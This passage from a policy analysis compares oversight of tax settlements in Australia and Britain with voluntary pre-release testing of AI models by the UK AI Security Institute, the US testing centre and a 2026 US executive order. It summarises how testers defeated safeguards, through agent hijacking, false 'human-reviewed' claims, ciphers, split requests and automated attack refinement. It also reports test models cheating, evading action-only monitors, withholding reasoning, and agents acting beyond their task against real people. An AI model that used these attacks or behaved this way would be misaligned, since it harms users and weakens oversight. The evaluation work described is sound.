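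In a later audit, ANAO found that the ATO made 648 settlements in 2016–17, accepting A$2.7 billion after originally claiming A$4.6 billion, a reduction of 41 per cent. The ATO might have lost some of those claims in court, so the A$1.9 billion difference is not necessarily revenue it gave up. Public Accountant reported from the same audit that large businesses often got smaller reductions than other taxpayers. In 2015–16 theirs averaged 26 per cent, the lowest of any group. These data do not support the common suspicion that large companies get the best deals, although their reductions may be smaller because the ATO makes more careful claims against them.

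According to JWS's *ATO's approach to settlements with Australia's largest taxpayers*, the judges found every settlement they reviewed in 2022–23 fair and reasonable. Officials may negotiate more carefully when they know a judge will read the file, or they may have been negotiating well already, as Park thought HMRC had. The favourable verdicts are consistent with either explanation, and also with a lenient standard of review.

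The judges see what parliament and the public cannot, an advantage over the British committee hearings. But the ATO appoints them and runs the programme, and they give their opinion only after the settlement is made. ATO (2024) confirms that tax secrecy still covers the details of a settlement. Since 2023 the ATO has published a yearly report on its settlements with public and multinational businesses. Outsiders can use it to follow the overall pattern, but they have to trust the judge's opinion of any particular settlement.

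### Publishing what companies pay

Every year the ATO must publish the income and tax of each large company by name. According to its *Report of entity tax information*, this now covers every company with an income of at least A$100 million. Until 2021–22, the threshold for Australian-owned private companies was A$200 million.

The latest figures, from October 2026, contain something for both sides:

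| | 2023–24 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies listed | 4,110 | 4,299 |
| Companies that owed no income tax | 1,136 (28%) | 1,149 (27%) |
| Total income tax | A$95.7 billion | A$87.5 billion |

Ministers celebrated the lowest share of companies owing no tax since the data was first published. Novaknown's *Australia’s Nil-tax Company Share Hit a Low* (2026) pointed out that the number of such companies had gone up. Neither figure is a good measure of conduct. The share can fall because more profitable companies enter the list, and total tax can fall because business is bad. The ATO attributed the latest drop in total tax mainly to weaker mining profits. Brownlee's *Weaker economic conditions lead to $8.2bn drop in taxes paid by corporates* (2026) also cites slower growth and high interest rates.

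The ATO does report better conduct. It says many of the Top 100 have moved out of high-risk arrangements, and its announcement *Large companies continue to pay record levels of tax* (2025) credits years of work by its tax avoidance taskforce. This is stronger evidence for the effect of reviews and audits than for the effect of publishing the yearly lists. The taskforce began in 2016, soon after the first lists appeared, so their effects are hard to separate.

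There is also evidence that publicity alone does not shame companies into paying. iTnews' *ATO outs tech giants with tiny tax bills* covered the figures for 2014–15. Ten years later, CICTAR's *Billions of dollars, none of it taxed* (2026), from a group that campaigns on corporate tax, repeated a newspaper's list of multinationals that still paid little or nothing, including Netflix and a Microsoft subsidiary. The newspaper called the pattern familiar. Such companies may be avoiding tax, or they may have made losses or have other lawful reasons for paying so little. The ATO, which had seen far more than the published totals, gave a high or medium rating to 22 of the 26 Top 100 companies that paid no tax for 2023.

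The lists are also weak because they cover companies separately and do not show how money moves within a multinational group. Australia began to address this on 12 November 2026, when the ATO published the first reports in which large businesses break down their revenue, profit and tax by country. According to the ATO's *New transparency milestone makes large business tax data public* (2026), they cover reporting periods that began on or after 1 July 2024. Readers can now look for a group that earns most of its revenue in Australia and most of its profit in a country with low taxes. Such a mismatch would not prove avoidance, but it would help journalists and members of parliament ask much better questions.

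## Britain's AI Security Institute

All four tax authorities could use legal powers when a company stopped cooperating. No British statute gives AISI the power to demand a model, examine one without the developer's consent, or delay a release.

The British government launched AISI at the AI Safety Summit in November 2023, building on a taskforce it had funded with £100 million earlier that year. According to AISI, eleven countries and the leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, agreed to work together on safety tests. AISI has relied on such promises ever since.

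The AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It had about two dozen researchers in February 2024 and more than 30 technical staff by that May. Bloomberg has described it as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world, according to Stan (2026) in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. Because AISI is publicly funded, its testers don't depend on developers for their salaries, though this doesn't rule out capture.

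AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) describes the institute as a secondary check and "not a regulator." AISI does not certify any system as safe, and it takes no responsibility for a developer's decision to release one. AISI is being honest about how young the science of evaluation is, but this modest role leaves the decision to release a dangerous model entirely to the company that built it.

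### From request to publication

AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, is the fullest public account of how a test works. AISI cannot test every model, so it picks those most likely to be dangerous, judging mainly by how much computing power went into training and how many people will be able to use the model. It gives the developer one code name and the test another, and tells only the staff who need to know.

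Before a model arrives, AISI's researchers choose the tasks, decide how to score them, measure how people or earlier models perform on them, and draft the report, including the kind of headline claims they expect to make. Research directors and outside advisers review the plan. AISI calls this preregistration and does it mainly to save time, but it also helps protect against leniency, because a tester who has already decided how to score and present a result can't easily present it more favorably after a call from the developer. However, AISI keeps its methods confidential so that nobody can prepare a model for the tests, which means only insiders can compare the plan with the published report.

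The developer then grants access, though it can refuse any of AISI's requests. AISI wants the version that the public will get and a version not trained to refuse harmful requests. If a model refuses to help with a weapon, a tester can't tell from the refusal alone whether the model lacks the knowledge or would share it with someone who asked more cleverly. AISI also asks to switch safeguards on and off, train the model further, see the developer's own results and talk regularly with its engineers. It wants a guarantee that the developer will not log the tests, because a developer that saw the questions could train its next model on them.

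Automated tests take a few days. If they turn up something worrying, specialists spend one or two weeks on tailored prompts and new attacks. If the worry persists, AISI brings in outside experts and sometimes runs trials with human volunteers, which can take several weeks. If these stages take three days, one week and three weeks, AISI needs 23 working days, plus time to check the results and write them up. Outside testers have had anywhere from less than a week to more than 20 working days before a release, and Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some now get far less time than they used to. AISI has considered doing most of its tests on an earlier, similar model, but it would have to show that the two were similar enough.

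AISI reports its findings to the developer before release, and the developer decides what to fix and when to launch. AISI publishes only some of its results, leaving out commercial secrets and anything relevant to national security. These exceptions are sensible, but AISI does not explain in its two accounts whether a developer can comment on a draft, who decides what counts as a commercial secret, or how many finished tests remain unpublished. A friendly tester could be lenient on all of these points without outsiders noticing.

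### What cooperation has achieved

In late 2024 AISI and the US centre published joint reports on two models they had tested before release, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Both reports covered biology, hacking and software development. o1 solved 45 per cent of 40 public hacking challenges, against 35 per cent for the best comparison model. The Claude report came out on 19 November, four weeks after the model's release, and the o1 report on 18 December, about two weeks after that model's release. Developers could therefore learn of problems before launch, but customers could not read the reports until afterwards.

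Better evidence of practical benefit comes from 2025. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how AISI attacked the safeguards meant to stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping with biological weapons. From May to August, the two teams met about once a week. AISI probed a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and AISI tried again. OpenAI gave the testers models without some of the usual guardrails, its internal rules on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the system that monitors for abuse. It also exempted their accounts from automatic bans.

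AISI described the weaknesses it found in more than a dozen detailed reports. Some of these reports led OpenAI to change the product, change how it enforced its rules, or retrain its filters. By the end, AISI judged the safeguards substantially stronger, because a universal attack now required sophisticated methods and set off many alarms while the testers were developing it.

Anthropic likewise let AISI and the US centre attack several versions of the filters on its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), one attack exposed a weakness too general for a simple patch, so the company restructured its safeguards.

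Testers without inside knowledge would probably have missed some of these flaws, which is the best argument for cooperation. But the companies wrote these accounts. AISI's own account, *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, is a few short paragraphs that acknowledge the companies' help and refer readers to their websites for details. OpenAI does not say how many reports led to no change, and neither company says how many serious flaws were still open at launch. When people had similar questions about HMRC's settlements, the National Audit Office could inspect the files.

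AISI also uses its access to inform the public about the field as a whole. Early on, it asked a set of models 101 microbiology questions and found that accuracy had risen from about 5 per cent to 60 per cent between 2021 and 2023. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, first published in December 2025, drew on two years of research on more than 30 systems. In 2026 AISI estimated that leading models that anyone can download were four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking ability, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. That April it tested a preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, this was the first model to finish AISI's 32-step simulated network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

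The most important of these publications may be *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026). Developers try to catch harmful behaviour by monitoring what a model does and the reasoning it writes down. Since May, AISI had used its pre-deployment tests to track how well this works. It found that many properties that make models possible to monitor were weakening, some faster than it had expected. Models increasingly solved hard problems without writing down their reasoning, and when told to break out of weak simulated environments, recent models more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions. These were artificial tests, so they don't show how often models evade monitoring in ordinary use. Still, a developer would have struggled to establish a trend across the industry, because it sees mostly its own models.

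### Signs of dependence

AISI meets most of the conditions that Ayres and Braithwaite associated with both cooperation and capture, including recruitment from the industry. In its first months it hired leaders from Google DeepMind, and in May 2024 it announced an office in San Francisco, near several of the developers it tests. Some hiring from the industry is unavoidable, but testers who hope to move to a developer are a greater concern. Regular figures on how many testers make that move, and how soon, would show how serious the problem is.

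AISI also does research with the companies. It lists a research agreement with Google DeepMind, a partnership with Microsoft that began in May 2026, and a study with Anthropic of how attackers might corrupt a model's training data. This work need not affect a test, but it gives AISI more to lose from a quarrel with a developer. Ministers have even more to lose, because they want the companies' technology and investment. When they renamed the institute in February 2025, they also announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services. Goldman Sachs could threaten to leave a banking code that the Chancellor had just celebrated, and a developer might have similar leverage over ministers.

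AISI's remit narrowed when it was renamed. A year earlier, it had tested whether a chatbot's career advice depended on social class. For a teenager interested in French and history, the chatbot recommended becoming a diplomat 93 per cent of the time when told that the parents were affluent, but only 13 per cent when told that they were less affluent. Fortune (2025) quoted Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, who thought the government no longer regarded such bias as a priority and wondered who would deal with it if AISI did not. His complaint was about the government's priorities rather than pressure from developers, so it is weak evidence of capture. AISI has also continued some work on social effects, including studies of political persuasion and of chatbots that flatter their users.

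Developers also control the timetable. OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent in July 2025 and GPT-5 in August while AISI was still testing their safeguards. OpenAI reasonably argues that continuing collaboration can go deeper than a single test before launch. Anthropic argues much the same, and reports that government testers found weaknesses both before and after its launches. But the same control over timing lets a developer launch even after a bad result.

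AISI responds to doubts about its independence by saying that outside testers have no commercial stake in the outcome and can choose which risks to examine. Its publications give this some support. In July 2026 it reported that models had cheated in all of its tests of hacking ability. On 28 September it reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks through the software supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI models had. AISI's access to OpenAI's newest models was in doubt by then, which would have given a captured tester a strong reason to withhold the finding.

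AISI was also fairly open about a failure of its own. In a test that began on 25 July 2026, AI agents built on models from OpenAI and another developer went beyond their task and acted against real people and organisations. According to OpenAI, AISI told the company on 3 August. AISI published a report that month and paused its riskiest tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) explains that AISI then tightened the agents' internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran, and that by 1 October it could resume most of its work. The incident gave developers a fair reason to ask how safely AISI would handle their next models.

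### The autumn of 2026

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to a limited group of approved partners on 1 September 2026 without letting AISI test it first. The Financial Times reported that this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from AISI before launch, and that comparable American organisations did get access. Anthropic did not explain the decision, saying only that the model was available to a set of American organisations and that it was working with the US government to include more partners in the US and abroad.

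*Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) relays reports of concern in Whitehall and at AISI. The government's public response was mild. A spokesperson said AISI was still working closely with its industry partners, "including Anthropic", and pointed out that AISI had just tested GPT-6 Astra before release.

*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) recounts that Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. A senior American official said that the United States wanted to secure its own systems before partners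 received the models, and that the companies were American. The official also said this was the policy for every new frontier model. That is hard to reconcile with AISI's early access to GPT-6 Astra, unless American testers had already finished testing it.

Anthropic appeared to be complying, but neither it nor OpenAI would comment. It is therefore unclear whether the request explains the earlier decision on Mythos 5.1. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model.

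Soon afterwards, on 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had dropped its objection and that developers could again give AISI early access. Reuters, in an account carried by the Straits Times as *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), reported that neither the administration nor the two companies had immediately responded. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, called the reversal a big win for Britain. Access seems to have returned, since AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published in December, gave results for a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November.

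The Next Web reported that observers had drawn different lessons from the loss of Mythos 5.1. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, wrote that an institute relying on volunteers "has no teeth" and that governments should make testing compulsory. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the decision to withhold the model a "worrying precedent", partly because AISI had more capacity than its American counterpart. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute thought that Washington increasingly treated its lead in AI as a security asset, and that no serious British strategy could depend on AISI for more than another two years. But withholding one model might have been a one-off decision rather than a policy. The events of October and November fit this more hopeful reading better than McBride's, though two months is a short time to judge a two-year forecast.

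The episode does not look like capture. On the public evidence, the American government, not the industry, restricted AISI's access, and AISI kept publishing unwelcome findings. In the repeated game described earlier, the developer cooperates because it expects to meet the tester again. Both sides still expected that here, but the arrangement broke down because the developers also had to keep on good terms with the White House. An arrangement based on goodwill needs the goodwill of everyone who can put pressure on the developer, whereas no foreign government could have removed HMRC's power to examine Vodafone's accounts.

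A British law requiring developers to submit models before selling them in Britain would have solved only part of the problem. It would not have covered Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was offering only to American organisations. It could have covered models on general sale, such as Claude Opus 5.5, but the developers would then have had to reconcile a White House request with a British legal duty, and they might have done so by launching later in Britain.

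### Plans for a law

The Labour government came to power in July 2024 promising binding rules for the companies that build the most powerful models. That November the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said that legislation the following year would make the developers' voluntary commitments binding and turn AISI into an arm's-length body. Parliament has not yet passed either proposal. Making AISI more independent of ministers would protect it from a government that is courting developers, but only a legal duty on developers would guarantee it access to their models for testing.

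On 22 September 2026 the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told the United Nations that Britain would work towards principles and standards for the secure development of the most capable AI systems. In October AISI published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), which sets out practices that might later become formal standards. In it, AISI says it is "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers.

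A parliamentary committee called in September for a dedicated AI bill. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026), Burnham indicated that international principles should come first. He hopes to secure agreement on them during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027, so AISI will probably need developers' consent for at least another year.

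## The US testing centre and its agreements with developers

The United States created its testing centre at about the same time as Britain, and developers' participation was likewise voluntary. After President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, the Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency that works on measurement and technical standards. NIST does not license products or fine companies, and the new institute had no power to make developers submit their models.

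In August 2024 the centre signed memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the centre would get access to each company's major new models before and after release, do joint research on testing and reducing risks, and suggest safety improvements. Jackson (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the memoranda were not legally binding. The companies signed them while California was considering a controversial AI bill, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024) noted. Companies that expect binding rules have a reason to volunteer for something milder, but the timing is weak evidence of that motive here, because leading developers had already made voluntary safety commitments to the White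 House in 2023, before the bill existed.

The Trump administration gave the centre a different purpose. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which NIST (2025) described as "industry's primary point of contact" in the US government. A few weeks later the administration's AI Action Plan told the centre to work with American developers and to study their Chinese competitors. In autumn 2026 the centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

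### What the agreements provide

On 5 May 2026 the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated the older ones with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit Lutnick's instructions and the Action Plan. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes some of the terms, but leaves out most of what an outsider would need to judge the centre's independence:

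| | Announced | Not announced |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Models before and after release | How long before release, and which models count |
| Safeguards | Developers "frequently" supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed | Whether the centre can insist on this |
| Secrecy | Testing can take place in classified environments | Who decides what stays secret, and for how long |
| Results | The centre shares information to encourage voluntary improvements | Whether a developer can edit, delay or block a public report |
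| The 2024 agreements | The two sides renegotiated them | What changed |

Classified testing is useful because testers can only tell whether a model gives correct advice on building a weapon by comparing its answers with information that the government will not release. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and they give the centre regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. This offers some protection against capture, since a developer that wanted a lenient assessment might have to win over several agencies, although all of them answer to the same president.

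The secrecy of the agreements themselves is harder to justify. The IRS publishes the memorandum that companies in CAP sign, and the Dutch government released an anonymised covenant when the Senate asked for one. Neither had to reveal anything about a company's tax affairs to do so, and publishing a standard agreement for AI testing would likewise reveal nothing about a model.

### Flaws found and fixed

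By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models. Like the Dutch authority's count of covenants, this figure measures activity. NIST did not say how many evaluations found a serious problem, or what the developers did about it.

The best example is from July 2025 and concerns ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that browses the web and carries out tasks for its user. Early access helped the centre's team learn how the product was built, and the team later attacked the released version. It found two conventional software flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker because of OpenAI's other protections. The team then combined them with agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. The attack worked about half the time. It would have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate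 the user on any website the user had logged into during that session.

OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day of the report. Their discovery is good evidence that the centre had a capable team, because a specialist in ordinary software security might have dismissed them and a specialist in language models might never have found them. It is weaker evidence for testing before release, since the product was already on sale.

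Anthropic credits American and British testers jointly with finding weaknesses in the filters on its Claude models, so the centre's share is unclear. In one attack, the testers falsely told a filter that a human had already reviewed the material. In others, they disguised a harmful request with a cipher or broke it into pieces that looked harmless. They also built a system that automatically improved a weak attack until it worked on a wide range of requests. Anthropic patched the first weakness and improved its detection of ciphers. When it described the work in September 2025, it was still using the automated attack to strengthen its filters.

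The centre's own account, CAISI (2025), is as brief as AISI's and also refers readers to the companies' websites. A company would naturally rather describe a flaw it fixed in a day than one it could not fix for months.

### What the centre has published

Going by NIST's list of the centre's publications and the reports themselves, the centre had published eight evaluations of particular developers' models by December 2026:

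| Published | Model | Developer | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded (with AISI) | Anthropic, US | Known tricks got past most of the safeguards tested |
| Dec 2024 | o1 (with AISI) | OpenAI, US | Better at hacking challenges than the models compared |
| Sept 2025 | R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | DeepSeek, China | Behind American models in performance, cost and security |
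| Dec 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI, China | The most capable Chinese model at its release, but behind leading American ones |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek, China | About eight months behind the American frontier |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Z.ai, China | Probably the most capable open-weight model at its release |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 (with AISI) | Moonshot AI, China | Far behind the best American models at hacking |
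| Sept 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Z.ai, China | The best open-weight model at hacking |

The centre has published two reports on American models and six on Chinese ones, two for each of the three Chinese developers. Both reports on American models date from 2024, and every report since the centre changed its name in 2025 is about a Chinese developer. None of the reports is about Google DeepMind, Microsoft or xAI.

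At most five of the eight reports had been published when the centre announced its total of more than 40 evaluations. If each report counts as one evaluation, at least seven in eight evaluations were unpublished at that point. The unpublished share could be lower, because NIST does not explain how it counts evaluations and the DeepSeek report alone compared seven models.

NIST's announcement of the DeepSeek results, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, reads partly like an advertisement. In it, Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". But the security findings were serious. With a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Agents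 built on it were also 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow a hijacker's instructions.

Other parts of the comparison were less even-handed. The announcement bases its claim that DeepSeek costs more on a single American model, which was 35 per cent cheaper to run at a similar level of performance. The centre also found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading narratives of the Chinese Communist Party four times as often as American models did. An American buyer might reasonably want to know this, but the announcement mentions no test for any other government's narratives, so this part of the exercise was unlikely to embarrass an American developer.

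The later reports are more measured. CAISI found Kimi K2 Thinking heavily censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, and published mathematics test scores of 93.1 per cent for Kimi and 91.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5. CAISI (2026) judged GLM-5.2 potentially harder to hijack than the other Chinese open-weight models it had tested. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that the centre considered V4 the most capable Chinese model it had assessed.

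Several of these reports do name American models, but as the standard against which the centre measures Chinese ones. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) does not name the American models it uses for comparison, as Shen (2026) noted in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent on a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, while the best American models averaged 76.2 per cent. On AISI's 32-step simulated network attack, Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, and the best American models completed 28.5.

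The main finding from such figures is that China is behind, but they also show that the models most capable of hacking in the comparison were American. The testers had switched off those models' safeguards to measure what they could do, so the danger they pose in practice depends heavily on how well the safeguards work when they are on. The centre has not published how well they work for the newest American models.

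### Explanations for the pattern

The centre may only have been following instructions. The Action Plan directs it to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models. The centre must also assess American models, but NIST mentions no instruction to publish those results.

Public warnings are also more useful for Chinese models. When the centre finds a flaw in ChatGPT, it can tell OpenAI, which can fix the version everyone uses. But most of the Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them, and nobody can recall the copies. People who run them on their own computers can get around even good safeguards. The warnings were also timely, since downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000 per cent between January and September 2025.

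Confidentiality probably explains some of the silence about American models, since a developer is unlikely to hand over an unreleased model if it expects the model's weaknesses to be published before launch. This reason is much weaker after launch, and the leading American models in the Kimi K3 report were already available to the public. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* shows that AISI, the report's co-author, had named American models in its own work, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

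National security is also only a partial explanation for withholding results. It is a good reason to withhold the details of an attack or anything learned from classified tests, but a poor reason to withhold a score, given that the centre published Kimi K3's.

American developers benefit from this pattern. The reports discourage customers from using free foreign competitors, which is close to what Stigler thought industries want from the state. Companies can also quote the reports. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a report by Anthropic on its Chinese competitor, cites the centre's finding that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model at hacking. Keeping test results private also spares American companies embarrassment.

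Carpenter and Moss, however, would want evidence that the companies sought this treatment, not just that they benefited from it, and that their efforts made a difference. An administration determined to stay ahead of China had its own reasons to order reports on Chinese models. The centre also published critical results on Anthropic in 2024 under an equally voluntary agreement, and AISI has continued to publish results on the same companies. Voluntary access alone therefore does not force a tester to keep quiet, and the more obvious change between 2024 and 2026 was in the government.

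The public record is better evidence of leniency than of capture. Publishing the weaknesses of one country's models while keeping the other's private is lenient toward the second country's developers, whatever the motive. If the renegotiated agreements give developers a veto over publication, and the developers asked for it, the evidence of capture becomes much stronger.

### Tester and point of contact

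HMRC's relationship managers looked after a company and also rated its tax risk. The US centre has a similar dual role for a whole industry. It tests developers' models, and it is the government's designated contact for developers who want to arrange tests, joint research or voluntary standards. In its 2025 account of its work with OpenAI and Anthropic, it described its task as protecting the private sector and American AI innovations from security threats. This description makes developers at least partly its clients. A tester can serve a client honestly, as a good accountant does, but someone else then has to look after people whose interests differ from the client's.

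The centre has also agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the federal government, evaluate AI systems before agencies use them. This could give the centre some of the leverage it otherwise lacks, because developers that want federal customers have a reason to submit to its tests. It also gives developers more reason to dispute an unfavourable result, since they could lose federal sales.

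ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. A small tester has to rely more on what developers tell it, and it may struggle to keep staff whom those developers would like to hire. OpenAI has urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support. This suggests that OpenAI does not want a weak tester, although it might still prefer a well-funded partner in Washington to a regulator with legal powers.

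People have moved between the centre and the developers from the beginning. The Commerce Department's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* named Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, as the centre's head of AI safety in 2024. Elizabeth Kelly, its first director, left in early 2025 and later joined Anthropic. These moves could be harmless, since Christiano knew from working at a developer how developers test models, and Kelly signed the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic before she joined Anthropic. Figures on how many technical staff have made similar moves would be more informative than a few well-known cases, because technical staff run the tests and draft the reports.

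In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, as the centre's director. Burns held the post for about four days. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the department thanked Burns and said it had decided to appoint someone else. MeriTalk cited a Washington Post report that officials had asked Burns to resign. Whatever the reason, Burns's quick departure suggests that Anthropic did not control the centre.

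The replacement, Chris Fall, came from the research nonprofit MITRE and had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration. Fall resigned on 20 July after three months, and Quartz (2026) reported that the department gave no reason. Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST only in June, took over as acting director and still held both posts in November. By then the centre had stopped publishing its research, and its officials were reporting informally to the White House.

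When directors change often, each has little time to grow too fond of the companies, but also little time to learn the work or gain the standing needed to refuse a request from a developer or a minister. Tax authorities rotate officials on purpose, but normally on a schedule and with a successor ready.

### The case for close ties

Supporters of the arrangement can argue that a more distant tester would find much less. Anthropic gave the government teams versions of its models ranging from unprotected to fully protected. The teams could develop an attack on the unprotected version and then adapt it to each added layer of defence. They also had descriptions of the safeguards, lists of known weaknesses, and the filters' scores for each message.

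Those scores help testers a great deal. If a filter blocks any message that scores above 0.5 for danger, an ordinary attacker who tries two wordings learns only that both were blocked. A tester who can see that the first scored 0.95 and the second 0.6 knows to keep improving the second. Anthropic's engineers were in touch with the testers every day during critical phases.

The government also contributes knowledge. Anthropic says officials know more than it does about intelligence work and how attackers operate. Some of that knowledge is secret, so the company cannot buy it from a consultant. Because each side has information the other needs, both have a reason to keep cooperating even if the test reports are critical.

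This is a strong argument for close technical contact but a weaker one for voluntary agreements, because a law could also give testers unprotected models, documents and filter scores. A law could not easily make an engineer volunteer that the testers were looking in the wrong place. Close contact also does not require a single office to test the developers' models, serve as their main contact in government and decide what the public should know.

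## The White House testing framework of 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which offered developers a second way to show unreleased models to the American government. The US centre kept its own agreements with the developers, but the order gave the leading roles to the Treasury and the security agencies.

### What the order provides

The White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave three departments 60 days to prepare the scheme: the Treasury, the Department of War (through the National Security Agency, or NSA) and Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency). They had to consult the National Cyber Director, who works in the White House, and NIST, the centre's parent, among others. Their tasks included developing classified tests of how well AI models can hack, which the NSA's director uses to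 decide when a model counts as a "covered frontier model".

The departments also had to design a voluntary framework with the developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and help officials choose "trusted partners" who get the model early, partly to protect critical infrastructure. The government's access period comes before the release to these partners. If the government used all 30 days and the partners then had the model for three weeks, the public would get it 51 days after the government did.

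The threshold concerns only hacking. A model that was unusually good at helping with biological weapons but mediocre at hacking could fall below it, although the US centre could still test that model under its own agreements.

The order states that nothing in the relevant section authorises compulsory licensing or clearance of new models, but it leaves officials' powers under other laws intact. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later. According to the *Complaint* (2026) filed by Protect Democracy, a nonprofit suing to obtain the scheme's documents, the department's export-control bureau on 12 June gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with a directive. Anthropic suspended access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 worldwide. Officials had never before used that export power to control access to an AI model. The bureau lifted the controls on 30 June.

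So a developer deciding in July whether to volunteer a model knew what could happen to one that officials disliked, but no published rule set out what might lead to another directive. Tax law, by contrast, sets out in advance what a company owes, and the company can go to court.

### The draft that Trump refused to sign

Trump had planned to sign a similar order on 21 May, with technology executives present, but called off the ceremony a few hours beforehand. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine compared the two versions and found only one substantive difference: the draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model.

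Trump told reporters that he disliked parts of the draft and did not want to endanger America's lead over China. Most of the rest of the account comes from unnamed sources. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that David Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had all spoken with Trump that morning or the evening before. Sacks, a venture capitalist, had been the White House's AI adviser until March, and Musk and Zuckerberg run companies that build frontier models. Semafor's sources said that the three persuaded the White House to drop the order, with help from sympathetic officials at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office.

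Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, cites a Politico report that Sacks told Trump he feared that voluntary vetting would work like a licence and slow releases, and that a later president could easily make it compulsory. A few days earlier, Sacks had reportedly said he would not oppose the scheme.

The lobbying probably happened, since several outlets gave much the same account, though they may have shared sources. Its influence is less certain. One of Axios' sources gave the main reason as Trump's own dislike of regulation. Officials were also quarrelling, with the Commerce Department trying to keep the lead on testing and the intelligence agencies trying to take it. The industry was also divided, since Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated that they favoured the scheme.

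The lobbyists also gained little. BGR (2026), a lobbying firm, suggested that Sacks had perhaps won the dispute over the delay but failed in his broader aim, because Trump soon signed practically the same document.

The one change, from 90 days to 30, matters to testers. A full series of tests like AISI's could take about 23 working days, and 30 calendar days contain at most 22 working days. Ninety days would have left about eight weeks for repairs and further tests. But some outside testers have had less than a week with a model, so 30 days would still be an improvement for them. Nobody has shown who asked for the shorter period. The companies had an obvious interest in it, and so did the president, who was worried about delays.

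### A framework without readers
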